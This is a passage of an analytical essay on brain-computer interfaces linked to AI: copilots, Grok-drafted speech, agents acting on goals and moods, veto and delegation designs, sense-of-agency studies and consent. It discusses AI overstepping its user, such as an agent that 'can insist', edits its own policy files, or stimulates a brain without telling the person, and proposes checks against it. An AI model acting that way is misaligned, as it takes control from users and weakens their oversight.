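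Eduardo Fernández, who directs a bioengineering institute at Miguel Hernández University of Elche, gives an outside view of the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025). He says the hard part is identifying the user's goal, such as a glass of water, because the movements that follow are fairly stereotyped. He thinks the AI identifies the goal without taking control away from the user. But he calls the study a preliminary proof of concept because it had one patient and no control group, and its tasks did not imitate daily life.

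The one patient also had paraplegia, which usually leaves the arms working. The people who would need such a robot can't move their arms, and they may produce different signals or tire sooner.

It is also less certain than Fernández suggests that the AI leaves control with the user. The researchers set the goals, so everyone knew in advance what counted as success. In a kitchen, someone may reach for a glass of milk, notice that the milk is off and change their mind halfway. A copilot that had already predicted the glass as the target would treat the change as noise and correct it. A test of control would therefore ask participants to switch targets partway through, or to choose an object the AI rates as unlikely, and would measure how often they succeed.

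The possible benefit is still large. A co-author told Carle Illinois College of Medicine's *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (2025) that a wearable copilot could let people do daily tasks that now require constant help from carers. Someone who waits twenty minutes for a carer to bring a drink already has little control over when they drink, so a copilot could leave them better off even if it sometimes picks the wrong cup.

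### Words from the brain and words from Grok

Speech BCIs depend on the AI's predictions even more than robotic arms do, because language is so predictable. *NeuroSkill™* (Kosmyna and Hauptmann, 2026) cites a 2016 review in which language models improved the typing accuracy of people with ALS by up to 84% in live spelling sessions. That figure is a best case, and it predates today's much stronger models. Anyone judging a speech BCI should ask for its accuracy with the language model on and off, because the difference shows how much of the output the brain signals could not have produced alone.

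It would also be worth separately testing sentences to which a language model assigns a low probability, such as those containing unusual names, jokes, or refusals of something people normally accept. Average accuracy hides errors on these sentences for the same reason it hid the lost "stops".

The faster a speech BCI responds, the less a language model can change what the user tries to say. Scientific American describes a BCI that speaks a man's words in a copy of his own voice within 10 milliseconds of the brain activity behind them. He can stress a word, ask a question in a questioning tone and hum notes at three pitches. Earlier systems took up to three seconds or waited until the user had finished miming a whole sentence. At 10 milliseconds, a language model has no later words to use as context, so it has less opportunity to replace his intended words with more probable ones. But other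 people also hear mistakes before he can fix them.

T15, a man with ALS, has a different safeguard. His system combines a speech decoder with cursor control, and UC Davis Health (2026) reports that he uses it at home to communicate and work without help from researchers. If the speech decoder gets a sentence wrong, he can use the cursor to correct it without relying on the decoder that made the error.

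Bradford Smith, Neuralink's third trial participant, has ALS and can't speak, and he lets an AI compose his sentences. Tangermann reports in *Nonverbal Elon Stan* that in 2025 Smith invited verified users of the social network X to ask him anything, and used Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company, to draft replies. When asked about it, Smith said he was responsible for the content but had used AI to draft it. His statement doesn't settle whether he would be legally responsible.

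Smith also uses Grok to talk to people in person. He told Fox News (*Brain implant enables ALS patient to communicate using AI*) that his chat app listens to the conversation, offers him several things to say and voices them with an AI clone of his old voice. When a friend needed a present for a girlfriend who loves horses, the app suggested a bouquet of carrots. Smith calls the app imperfect but says it keeps him in the conversation.

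Unlike a speech decoder, Grok writes replies from the conversation alone, and Smith uses his brain signals only to choose one. If the app showed him four replies, his choice would supply 2 bits of information. A 20-word reply contains about 100 letters, or roughly 100 bits at one bit per letter. By this crude measure, Smith would have provided about 2% of the message.

The measure is unfair to Smith in one respect, because choosing well can take a lot of judgement, as when an editor picks one headline from four. Smith can also read each reply before he sends it and type his own if none will do. But typing takes longer, and the conversation moves on while he types. This delay is the main pressure on his control. His app could record how often he rejects every option. If he almost never does, either the suggestions are excellent or he has stopped trying to say things they leave out, and he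 is the best person to ask which.

His friends hear all of this in his own voice. They can't tell a sentence he composed from one he selected unless he tells them or the app labels it.

### Agents that work from goals and moods

Smith still chooses every reply, but some researchers propose giving the AI a goal and letting it find the steps. In *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents should become active partners of BCI users instead of passive processors of their signals. In their main example, someone with severe paralysis wants to change something at home and forms a general goal instead of spelling out commands. The agent interprets the goal and asks clarifying questions, which the person answers yes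 or no through the BCI.

Most of the difficulty is in interpreting what the person wants. Present decoders work from attempted movements, including attempts to speak, which are tied to particular muscles, but a goal such as "make the room comfortable" is not. The agent is supposed to fill this gap by asking questions. In principle it can do so quickly, since each clear yes or no can halve the possibilities, and ten answers could pick one goal out of 1,024. But this only works if the agent's list includes what the person wants. If the person wants a visitor to leave, questions about the heating and the blinds won't identify that goal, however many the person answers.

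The same problem arises when an agent designs the screen. Chen and colleagues describe a speller in which users choose items by looking at patches that flicker at different rates, and a language model creates the patches and the interface around them. This makes the speller much more flexible, but the agent now decides which choices exist and also helps the user pick one. A permanent "none of these" option would be a protection that is easy to add.

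Chen and colleagues also give the case against their idea. Language models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, so users have to keep checking. Finding and fixing an error may take several rounds of questions over a very slow connection, and the user ends up supervising the machine that was meant to help. They reply that models are becoming more reliable, and that agents can state how confident they are and learn from corrections. This reply is reasonable, but it leaves out how errors accumulate over long tasks. An agent that completes each step correctly 95% of the time will complete ten steps without an error only about 60% of the time. Better models will raise both figures, but people will also give them longer tasks.

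The paper reports no experiment with users. A related system, NeuroSkill, by Nataliya Kosmyna of the MIT Media Lab and Eugene Hauptmann, is software that anyone can install, but it also comes without a user study. It takes signals from wearable devices such as the Muse headband. A model trained on such recordings turns the signals into lists of numbers, with similar brain states getting similar numbers. The software links these numbers to labels such as "working" or "tired", and an agent called NeuroLoop uses the result when selecting actions.

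In one demonstration, the user types "I feel sad". NeuroLoop fetches the latest brain data and recent labels, adds its own label for how the user feels, and responds. When the user types "I'm also tired", it fetches the sleep data. It then proposes a guided exercise and waits for the user to agree. Kosmyna and Hauptmann write that NeuroLoop "can insist on" the exercise, depending on how serious the user's message is.

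These demonstrations begin with something the user typed, but NeuroSkill can also respond to implicit requests, meaning brain data with no words attached. For example, if a student drifts off into social media, the system is supposed to detect the change and start an exercise to restore concentration. The student gives no command, though studying was the student's own goal. Kosmyna and others had earlier worked on NeuroChat, an AI tutor that makes its explanations simpler or harder depending on how engaged the learner's EEG suggests they are.

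Software that acts on a person's mental state has to recognise the state and then guess what the person would want done about it. A decoder of attempted speech only has to guess what the person is trying to say. Kosmyna and Hauptmann describe a traveller stuck at Boston's airport who is about to miss her parents' anniversary party. An agent could read her anger correctly but make it worse by telling her to breathe deeply when she would rather be left alone. They hope the agent will learn this from her reactions, but it would have to make the mistake a few times first.

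Frequent checking multiplies the first kind of error. Software that checks for distraction once a minute makes 480 checks in an eight-hour day, and if only 2% of them are wrong, it will interrupt the user needlessly about ten times. Wearable sensors also slip and pick up noise, as the paper acknowledges. Because NeuroLoop adds labels itself, a wrong "sad" label on Monday might become part of the evidence for another on Tuesday. Asking the user to confirm each label before the software stores it would break that cycle.

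The developers' program can run entirely offline, which keeps the data on the user's computer, and they say users must be able to switch it off. They also object to parents using it to control their children. Yet their ethics statement promises a system designed to avoid "influence over a user's free will", which is hard to reconcile with an agent that insists. A user may have asked for that insistence, as a client might ask it of a coach, but the user should decide how far the agent may go.

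### Confirmation, veto and delegation

The designer of a link has to choose what happens when the person does nothing. Take a woman who can't move or speak and wants her sister to come to dinner on Friday. Her agent has to message the sister, order and pay for food, and reschedule her carer's evening visit. It could ask her to confirm every act or only the consequential ones. It could announce each act and give her time to veto it, or it could arrange the whole dinner without checking with her and report when it has finished.

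| Arrangement | If she does nothing | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm every act | Nothing happens | She approves without reading, or the decoder takes her "no" for a "yes" | Approvals come faster than she could read; she accepts errors planted as a test |
| Confirm consequential acts | Minor acts go ahead | The software treats an important act as minor | She later undoes things it never asked her about |
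| Veto | Each act goes ahead | She objects too late, or the decoder misses her objection | Objections arrive just after the deadline; vetoes stop when the signal gets worse |
| Delegate a goal | The whole plan goes ahead | The agent has the wrong goal, or reaches the right one in a way she would refuse | The result surprises her although each step fits the recorded goal |

Asking the user to confirm every act is probably safest for the first few acts, but the chance of a misreading grows with each confirmation. Suppose dinner takes 20 approvals and the decoder reads the user's answers correctly 95% of the time. The chance that it reads all 20 correctly is only 36%. Misreading a "yes" delays the user by a few seconds, but if the decoder misreads a "no", the AI might send a message the user can't take back. Asking twice before a payment would cut the risk of an unwanted one from 5% to 0.25%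 if the two errors were independent. They often won't be, because a shifted electrode or the user's tiredness will affect both answers.

A user's attention is harder to measure than the decoder's accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest measuring the percentage of interactions in which users override or challenge the agent, and treat a higher figure as a sign of critical thinking. But the figure is ambiguous on its own. Suppose an agent makes 100 proposals, 10 of them bad. One user rejects exactly those 10, while another rejects 10 at random, catching only one bad proposal on average. Both score 10%, and a user with a terrible agent would score higher than either. To tell these users apart, the designer has to know which proposals were bad, and so has to insert a few harmless errors and check whether the user catches them. Users should agree to such tests beforehand.

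If the agent asks only about consequential acts, she has fewer questions to answer and more energy for each, but it is hard to define which acts are consequential. Moving the carer's visit looks like a small change to a calendar, but without the carer she can't get to bed. A fixed list, such as payments and messages to other people, is easy to understand but would miss this. An AI that judged each case might catch it, but it would also be deciding when anyone checks its work. A sensible compromise is a fixed list that she can extend but the agent can't shorten, plus a weekly review of a sample of the acts it didn't ask about. How reliable the agent must be before she can safely leave the rest unchecked is a question about trust.

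A veto saves still more effort but treats silence as consent. Her silence could also mean that she is asleep, that she didn't notice the message or that the implant has lost its signal. The agent should therefore wait unless it has recent evidence that she is awake and the connection works. Some people may not be able to use a neural veto at all. According to Chen and colleagues, 15 to 30% of BCI users never gain reliable control, despite extensive training.

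The arithmetic of "stop" and "stay" also applies here. People rarely veto a good agent, so a language model will learn that objections are unlikely and will lower the probability of an objection even when the person is making one. The stop command should therefore bypass the language model. Better still, the person should give it with a different part of the body if they can control one, for example by blinking or sniffing.

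NeuroSkill has an off switch, but it can't replace a veto over individual actions because it stops everything at once. Someone who also speaks through the system would have to give up speaking to cancel a pizza order.

Delegating the goal spares her the most small decisions but gives her the least warning of trouble. The agent may invite the sister's husband, whom she can't stand, because he usually comes too. The agent would not classify any of its steps as an error, so an error log would not reveal the problem. The designer has to check whether the agent's actions surprise her, for example by occasionally asking her to predict what it did and comparing her answer with the record. This check would also give some evidence of whether she feels the action was her own, though that feeling can be wrong.

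Delegation is safer if the agent writes the goal down in plain words and the user approves it before the agent starts. The user can correct a goal such as "Dinner with my sister on Friday, just the two of us, under £40", and other people can compare the result with it. NeuroSkill comes close to this, because users can describe their goals and limits in text files. Kosmyna and Hauptmann suggest that someone with ALS could write such policies and let the agent carry out tasks under them. But the agent can edit those files and most of its own source code, except for a core part that is read-only for safety. It also can't alter its record of the user's state of mind. The user's limits should be in the read-only part too, so that only the user can change them.

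The woman can choose different arrangements for different tasks. She could delegate the menu, keep a veto over the messages to her sister, and confirm the payment and the change to the carer's visit. If the implant's signal became noisy that evening, the agent could switch to asking her before each act, preferably through a channel that still worked, and leave the rest of the dinner planning until morning.

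## Checking that actions and decisions remain the person's own

The woman who let her agent plan the menu for Friday's dinner may later remember the menu as her own choice. Her memory would not settle whether she caused the choice, whether she felt she was making it at the time, or whether the menu fits her values. In ordinary life nobody needs to separate these questions, because someone who lifts a cup causes the movement, feels that they cause it and usually wants the drink.

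A brain link can make it unclear, even to the user, whether the user controlled an action. In *Tracking the Sense of Agency in BCI Applications*, van Acken (2012) repeats Pim Haselager's example of Fred, who hits a man called Ken while driving a wheelchair with a BCI. Fred may have failed to produce the right brain signals, or the BCI may have misread them. In either case, the chair may have taken over without telling him, using its own guess about where he wanted to go. When the chair takes Fred where he meant to go, he may still not have driven it there, even if he feels that he did.

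A BCI also removes some of the evidence people normally use to tell their own actions from other events. It acts on the world without going through the muscles, as Steinert et al. (2018) point out. Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021), in *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, add that users get no bodily feedback from the movement, have less control and tire more.

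### Claiming an action the machine performed

The sense of agency is the feeling of having caused an action. Part of it is immediate. On one common theory, the brain predicts what a movement will look and feel like, and the movement feels like the person's own if what they then sense matches the prediction. Another part is a judgement people make when they think about what happened. The psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley proposed that people judge an action to be theirs when a thought came shortly before it, the thought matched the action, and nothing else seemed to have caused it.

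An AI in a link could meet all three of their conditions even if the person had caused nothing. It would act just after the person thought of the action, do what the person had in mind because it is good at predicting that, and be invisible.

Bashford and Mehring (2016) came close to testing this in *Ownership and Agency of an Independent Supernumerary Hand*. They fitted 36 people with EEG caps and projected a virtual hand onto the table between each person's real hands. They asked participants to imagine seeing the virtual hand close whenever a cue appeared, and told them that a computer would recognise the imagined movement and carry it out. In fact, the EEG was not connected, and the hand closed at random in 80% of the trials. Afterwards, 29 of the 36 participants reported at least some control over it.

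The researchers also measured how much participants' real hands sweated when the virtual fingers occasionally appeared to break with a cracking sound. Participants sweated much more when they believed they were in control than at the start and end of the experiment, when they knew they weren't. They imagined the same movement throughout, so the difference came from their belief.

Participants had little chance to find out whether their attempts closed the virtual hand, because they were always cued to try and never saw what happened when they didn't. Someone who presses a fake button at a pedestrian crossing has the same problem, because the light always changes eventually. A person linked to an AI could find out more by sometimes deliberately holding back.

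In *BCI and a User's Judgment of Agency*, Vlek, van Acken and colleagues describe two opposite mistakes. In an illusion of control, people claim an action they did not cause, and in automatism they cause an action without feeling that they did. *Mine Works Better*, a later paper on BCIs in virtual reality, cites the group's two pilot experiments as showing that people can feel agency with no actual control. For his thesis, van Acken had six students use a sham BCI that seemed to make a virtual hand give a thumbs-up or an "okay" sign. The movements were recorded in advance, and in 6 of the 60 trials the hand made the wrong sign by design. The students still rated their agency higher than people in an earlier experiment by Wegner, who had watched another person's hands move where their own would be. This evidence is weak because the sample was small and the comparison was with another laboratory's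 results, but it agrees with the larger study.

Real BCIs produce the illusion in a milder form when software adds unearned successes. *Mine Works Better* reports an experiment in which people controlled a robot with a genuine success rate of 80% and rated their sense of agency at 3.1 out of 7. When the researchers added enough false successes to reach 90%, the rating rose to 4.6. In another experiment, flattering feedback helped weak users improve but made skilled users worse. An AI that corrects users without telling them could therefore make them feel more capable while their own signals get worse.

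People aren't always misled this way. In *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces*, a 2025 study of a consumer headset, all seven participants felt only partial or low control, and some gave the computer part of the credit. The interviews in *What is it like to use a BCI?* suggest why. Effort alone did not make users feel that they had caused a result; it also had to be the result they intended. Users therefore treat success as evidence of their own agency, even though a capable AI can produce that success.

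### Nancy Smith's piano

Nancy Smith had the opposite experience. A car crash in 2008 left her paralysed from the neck down, and years later she joined a trial led by Richard Andersen, a neuroscientist at the California Institute of Technology. She had one implant in her motor cortex and another in her posterior parietal cortex, an area involved in planning. When she imagined playing an on-screen keyboard, the BCI played simple tunes such as "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". According to Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?*, she said, "It felt like the keys just automatically hit themselves without me thinking about it."

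Andersen's explanation is that the BCI could detect her intention hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously tried to play. The note could then arrive too early to meet Wegner and Wheatley's first condition, that the thought comes before the action. If Andersen is right, she wanted the music and caused it, but didn't feel that she was playing.

She also said that the piano seemed to know the tune. Another possible explanation is that software that has learned a familiar melody could supply notes the player never intended. As with the UCLA copilot, a sudden change of mind would distinguish between the two explanations. If the player tries a wrong note on a whim and the piano plays it, she is in control, even if it feels strange.

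Early detection also has a drawback that does not depend on feelings. People sometimes change their minds between preparing to act and acting, and a machine that acts on the preparation takes away that time. This hardly matters for playing a note on a piano, but it would for sending a message or making a payment. A system could detect the intention early and still wait to act. *Sense of Agency in Closed-loop Muscle Stimulation* (Gehrke, Terfurth and Gramann, 2024) describes a system that detects the readiness potential, a change in brain activity that precedes a voluntary movement, and uses it to cue a finger tap so that the machine's help fits the user's intention.

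Companies still have a reason to make their devices act early, because it makes them faster. In unpublished work, Synchron's researchers have decoded an error signal that occurs just before a user selects the wrong option on a screen. Tom Oxley, who runs the company, says correcting such mistakes automatically would improve performance but would mean acting on the user's behalf. Matt Angle of Paradromics describes a "dial" between agency and speed. He asks whether people who give up some control will find the resulting actions alien or come to feel they had wanted them all along.

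The second outcome would be harder to notice, because nobody would complain. Nita Farahany, an ethicist at Duke University, sees an early case in Bradford Smith's use of Grok. She thinks that what people express becomes part of who they are, so a chatbot that mediates everything a person says could gradually change that person. If so, asking Smith whether a reply sounds like him would become less informative over time. Her concern is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect in a BCI user. Maryam Shanechi, an engineer at the University of Southern California, doubts predictions that BCIs will read and steer subconscious wishes, because training data limit what BCIs can decode.

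### Six people with a seizure-prediction implant

Even a device that takes no action can change how much control people feel they have. In an Australian trial, 15 people with drug-resistant epilepsy received an implant that learned to recognise the brain activity that came before their seizures. Electrodes on the surface of the brain sent recordings to a unit under the collarbone, and a hand-held device warned the patient with lights and sounds. The implant did not stimulate the brain, and the patient decided whether to take medicine, sit down somewhere safe or carry on.

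Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the 15 patients, five in person for about an hour each and one by email. Four felt more confident or more in control. Patient 1 could get on with what he wanted to do, such as playing cricket. Patient 4 ignored the device and did not see it as part of themselves.

Patient 6 identified with the device more than the other patients did. At first it was "like an alien", but she came to say "it was me, it became me". She could now bake and shower safely, which had been dangerous before, and she slept better. She also said that nothing could stop her, which Gilbert and colleagues treat as a possible sign that she overestimated her abilities. She had become freer, but her feeling of power may have grown faster than her freedom.

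Patient 3 had the worst experience. She had coped with epilepsy by pretending it didn't exist, and had felt strange only during seizures. With the implant, she felt ill and different from everyone else all the time. Although the device took no decisions away from her, it made her feel that she had no control, "because it was always beeping and always red", and she became depressed again.

Gilbert and colleagues attribute her distress to the clash between the warnings and her picture of herself, together with her history of depression. The frequency of the warnings could also have contributed. Someone who is warned twice a week can assume the rest of the week is fairly safe, but someone who is warned constantly has nothing to plan around. An AI that comments on its user's state all day could have the same effect, even if every comment were accurate.

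Six interviews can't show how common either reaction is, and people's accounts of themselves may be wrong, as Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge. Better evidence is scarce. In *Using brain-computer interfaces*, Kögel, Schmid and colleagues (2019) found 73 studies that applied social research methods to BCIs. Most examined whether the technology worked and was easy to use, and few looked closely at how users saw themselves. In one that did, 15 people with brain stimulators discussed a future version that would adjust itself. Some expected it to help them express themselves better, and others feared it would distort their sense of who they were.

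### Whether accurate advice leaves room to disagree

The seizure device predicted one kind of event, but a general AI might predict the outcomes of most of a person's choices, and would usually be right. Miletić and Gilbert (2020), in *Does AI Brain Implant Compromise Agency?*, argue that this creates a problem for anyone who tries to be rational. A rational person follows the best available evidence, so if that evidence is the AI's prediction, they have to follow it. The more accurate the prediction becomes, the less room the person has to decide otherwise.

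The argument can be put in numbers. Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability *h*, the AI does so with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and

probability that the AI is right = a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

Someone who is right 70% of the time should defer to an AI that is right 80% of the time, but by a narrow margin, because the AI will be right in 63% of their disagreements. That share rises to 79% if the AI is 90% accurate, and to 98% if it is 99% accurate. In that last case, the two would disagree on about 30% of questions, and the person would have a good reason to defer on nearly all of them.

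Miletić and Gilbert reply that this need not limit self-determination and may even strengthen it. Good advice helps people reach their goals by removing options that would fail. A walker with an accurate map considers fewer routes than one who is lost, but is more likely to get home.

This reply works well for questions of fact, such as how likely a seizure is this afternoon. Whether Patient 1 should play cricket also depends on how much he loves the game and how much he minds being hurt, so he can accept the AI's estimate of 30% and still make the decision himself. Patient 4 may have had a good reason for ignoring the device, such as not wanting to think about epilepsy all day.

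The reply is weaker if the AI also decides what counts as the best result. A recommendation to stay at home includes a judgement about what a game of cricket is worth, and someone who accepts it because the AI is good at predicting seizures has let the AI make that judgement too. An AI could also learn how the person weighs such things and predict their final choice. Prediction alone would not take away any freedom, just as a friend who knows what someone will order in a restaurant doesn't take away their choice. But if the AI acts on its prediction, the person loses the chance to choose differently.

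Depending on the AI may also weaken the person's ability to judge its advice. In *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*, Erler and Müller (2025) see nothing wrong with a man leaving his retirement savings to an adviser because he would rather spend his time on other things than learn about investment, even if his financial skills never develop. They worry more about someone who leaves serious moral choices to an AI and can defend those choices only by repeating its explanation. As an alternative, they describe an AI that asks questions and makes the user work out an answer. This would preserve the user's skill at moral reasoning but take longer, and developers of brain-AI links mainly promise speed.

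### Richter's three levels of autonomy

An assessment that only asks whether a person meant to do something would miss this kind of dependence. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, argues that nobody can properly assess agency without also assessing personal autonomy, and divides autonomy into three levels:

- Operational autonomy is freedom to choose the means to a given end. A driver-assistance system in a car has some of it.
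- Strategic autonomy is freedom to choose or rank goals within a wider aim. A self-driving car that takes a detour to avoid traffic has some of this too.
- Moral autonomy is the ability to recognise a principle as one's own reason for acting. Richter thinks that only people have it.

Richter is responding to Schönau and colleagues, who had developed a way of questioning BCI users about four aspects of agency: responsibility, privacy, authenticity and trust. They treat agency as more basic than autonomy, since a person has to be able to act before anyone can ask whether the act was autonomous. Richter argues that autonomy is more basic. Nobody calls it an action when sugar dissolves in water. A person's behaviour becomes an action only because the person can take a position on it, for example by accepting it, regretting it or giving a reason for it, and Richter counts this ability as autonomy.

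The dispute is partly about words, because Richter's operational autonomy covers much of what other people call agency. But the levels help with hard cases. For example, a good person who has been brainwashed into doing harm intends what she does and plans it well, so she would pass a test of whether she controlled her actions. Richter accepts that she acts autonomously at the first two levels, but her moral autonomy is in doubt. An AI that gradually changed a linked person's goals could produce the same result, and that person might report feeling fully in control.

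Under Richter's practical rule, a BCI may take over operational or strategic tasks if this preserves or increases the patient's autonomy. A speech decoder that helps someone talk again clearly meets this condition. Autonomy is at risk when the system chooses or changes goals in ways the person can't understand, assess, challenge or interrupt.

Richter discusses a fictional case from Schönau and colleagues. Cora has severe depression and an implant that stimulates her brain whenever it detects signs of a low mood. If she goes to a funeral, sadness is the right response, but the device has no information about the funeral and might lift her mood anyway. She could then find herself cheerful without knowing why. Richter suggests that the device should ask before it stimulates, but admits that this would be impractical several times a day and that a depressed person may not want to switch it on.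 Cora could perhaps set a rule in advance, such as no adjustments for the rest of the day after she presses a button. This would let her decide when to pause the stimulation without having to approve it each time.

### Whether the AI could be part of the person's mind

Some philosophers would say that when a linked person relies on an AI, the AI has become part of their mind, so they aren't handing over their thinking. The idea comes from *The Extended Mind* (1998), by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, which imagines Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address where other people would remember it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does the job of a memory and should count as one.

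Clark later gave three conditions, which Erler and Müller summarise. The resource must be reliably available and typically used, the person must accept what it provides more or less automatically, and they must be able to get the information easily when they need it. A link could meet the first and third conditions better than a notebook, as long as its battery, network and subscription last.

The second condition is the difficult one. Otto can accept what his notebook contains because he wrote it himself. A general AI produces sentences and plans that its user has never seen before, and some of them are wrong. If the user checks them, the AI no longer meets the condition. An AI therefore qualifies most easily as part of a person's mind when that person supervises it least. Meeting this standard is a poor reason to trust the result.

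The conditions also leave out whose purposes the resource serves. Otto's notebook has no goals, but an AI agent might pursue one that its developer gave it or that it acquired in training. Erler and Müller warn that a company could program an AI adviser to steer users towards the company's interests. If Otto's wife secretly rewrote his notebook every night, he would still consult it constantly and believe what he read, but few people would call her changes his own thinking. A reasonable extra condition for an AI would be that the user can inspect and correct its goals. Erler and Müller consider the idea of the extended mind too controversial to settle the matter.

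An implant may more plausibly count as part of the person if it only carries out movements. In *Consent in flux*, Zhao and Lin (2026) note that some users stop talking about moving a robotic arm and say "I moved my arm". They also cite a patient who said she lost a part of herself when her seizure-prediction implant was removed. They do not think this happens to every user, and they look for a combination of direct connection to the brain, lasting dependence and the experience of the device as part of oneself. A link could have all three and still contain an AI whose goals are not the person's. Someone who rightly regards the electrodes as part of their body might therefore be wrong to regard the AI as part of their mind.

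The question of whose decision it was would change again if the AI had experiences or a point of view of its own. Richter does not think that technology can reach moral autonomy, because this depends on two beings recognising each other as responsible, and a machine can't want something else and refuse to act for that reason. If Richter is wrong about some future AI, a link would join two parties. Calling the AI an extension of the person's mind would then ignore one of them, and a decision could belong to both.

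### Whether the original person would survive a merge

When people ask whether someone would still be the same person after merging with AI, they may be asking whether the person's character would change or whether that individual would still exist.

Burwell, Sample and Racine (2017), in *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces*, reviewed 42 publications and found that most of the disagreement about changes of character was over whether they matter, not whether they would happen. Some writers point out that a holiday or a glass of wine also changes people, and that a serious illness has often changed patients far more than a BCI would. One researcher thought it would be arrogant to refuse people a device because it might alter their identity. Others think that widespread changes in the brain deserve more concern. The first group is right that change alone isn't harm, since Patient 6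 welcomed hers. But people usually know when they have drunk wine, and its effects wear off by morning, whereas changes from a BCI could go unnoticed or last longer.

In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider asks whether a person would survive merging with AI. Enthusiasts for merging often assume that a person is a pattern of information and goes wherever the pattern goes. Schneider objects that a computer could run two copies of the same pattern. The copies could live separate lives, so they can't both be the original person. Having the right pattern is therefore not enough to be that person, and someone who replaced their brain with chips might die and leave behind a being that remembered their life. A radical enhancement would also change the pattern, so the person might not survive even by the enthusiasts' own standard.

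Schneider's argument applies most directly to uploading, which Buterin sees as a possible later step. The links companies are planning add electrodes and leave the brain in place, so they give no particular reason to think the person has ceased to exist. McConaghy's chip is a less clear case because it would grow to a thousand times the power of the brain. If it did nearly all the thinking, the brain might survive as a small part of something else. The person would have some protection if they could disconnect and still remember their life, recognise their friends and explain their plans. If they gradually lost that ability, the merge would be turning into the replacement Schneider warns about.

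### Checks for users and clinicians

No single test can cover cause, feeling and values. Each session of the checks below would take an afternoon or less. The last column matters because a worrying result can have a harmless cause.

| Check | What it helps to find out | Worrying result | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user holds back at random moments | Whether the user causes the action | The action happens anyway | The decoder misread noise |
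| The user says who performed each of a mixed set of actions | Whether the sense of agency is accurate | The user claims the AI's actions as often as their own | The actions were too alike to tell apart |
| The user gives reasons before seeing the AI's | Whether the decision reflects the user's values | The user can only repeat the AI's past explanations | Tiredness, or difficulty in speaking |
| The user makes similar choices with the link on and off | Whether the link changes decisions | Choices differ more than they normally would | Treatment has relieved pain or depression |

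The second check must include actions by both the person and the AI, because claiming most of her own actions doesn't by itself show that a user has a good sense of agency. Suppose each performs 50 actions. If she claims 45 of her own and 40 of the AI's, she can hardly tell the two apart, whereas claiming only 5 of the AI's would show that she can. As with planted errors, she should agree to the test beforehand.

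Interviews would add information missing from the counts. Schönau and colleagues suggest asking users whether they feel they intentionally control the movements made through the device, and whether they trust themselves when using it. Richter advises interviewers to check what people mean by their answers, because a patient may use "autonomy" to mean independence from carers while the researcher means self-determination. Patient 3's experience suggests starting interviews before surgery, with questions about how the person sees their illness and whether they have been depressed. Gilbert and colleagues go further and say it may be permissible to refuse an implant to someone who already has difficulty with their self-image. That seems too strict based on one distressed patient, and a trial period with fewer warnings might be enough.

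The most direct way to look for an influence on values is to compare a person's choices with the link on and off, but people are inconsistent even without a link. A clinician could give the user the same 40 everyday choices in two sessions with the link off, then repeat them in slightly different words with it on. If 4 answers change between the two "off" sessions and 5 change when the link is on, the extra change could be ordinary inconsistency. If 14 change when it is on, the user and the clinician should go through them together. For someone who can't speak without the BCI, the "off" sessions would have to keep a simple decoder running and switch off only the AI's suggestions. The user should also answer the questions before receiving the link, because months of use could change their choices even when it is off.

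If a person chooses differently with the link on than with it off, the difference alone does not show which choices are their own. Richter discusses a 62-year-old Dutch man whose brain stimulator treated his Parkinson's disease but left him in a manic state that drugs could not control. Doctors considered him unable to give informed consent while the stimulator was on. Some philosophers have suggested that he might have felt more authentic in that state, but Richter objects that this is speculation without the man's own account. Most linked people would presumably face milder conflicts, and a clinician could ask them in each state what they think of the choices they made in the other state. For decisions that can wait, such as selling a house, the person could make it a rule to go ahead only after reaching the same answer with the link on and with it off.

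## Obtaining consent and keeping a way out

Comparing choices made with the link on and off can't help someone decide whether to get a link in the first place, because they have never experienced one. They have to rely on what the clinic and the company tell them, and some of what matters most may still be unknown.

Consent to a medical procedure is valid if the person can understand and weigh the choice, has the relevant information, decides voluntarily and can withdraw later. Linking a brain to an AI makes each condition harder to meet.

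### How a link strains consent

A surgeon can describe an electrode and give complication rates, but nobody can describe a general AI's future behaviour in the same way, because it depends on situations that haven't arisen yet. The developer will also replace the AI during the life of the implant. Electrodes can last for years, so someone who has surgery in 2027 might be connected to a different AI through the same implant in 2034.

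A company can describe limits in advance, for example that the AI can't stimulate the brain, spend money or send recordings to anyone else. Patients already accept uncertainty on similar terms. A surgeon who doesn't know how far a tumour has spread can agree with the patient before the operation on what not to remove. Consent to a brain link could work the same way, as long as the limits stay in place when the AI changes.

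Capacity is a problem because the device may alter the patient's wishes. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of the removal of brain and spinal implants, describes a woman whose brain stimulator did nothing for her obsessive-compulsive disorder but made her much happier. She asked to keep the stimulation. Another woman had a stimulator for severe depression, attempted suicide and refused to have the device removed. Either wish might have come from the stimulation. But any treatment that works makes patients want to keep it, so the device's influence alone is not a good reason to overrule them. It would help to know what each woman had said before surgery about the results she would welcome.

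*The Ethics of Thinking with Machines* (Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, 2023) points out that people often decide first and find their reasons afterwards, so being unable to explain a choice doesn't prove that it was someone else's. However, an AI that learned which reasons a person finds acceptable could shape both the choice and the explanation. The paper describes a fictional woman, Alice, whose AI detects signs of depression and stimulates her brain without telling her. Over several weeks she becomes cheerful and "shallowly content", but feels alienated from her new personality.

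Alice at least notices the change. If her AI had made the change fit her usual reasons, she might have noticed nothing and fluently explained why she wanted to keep the device. No known BCI does this, but an easy precaution is to keep the AI out of any conversation about whether the person still wants the device.

### A proposed limit on authentic consent

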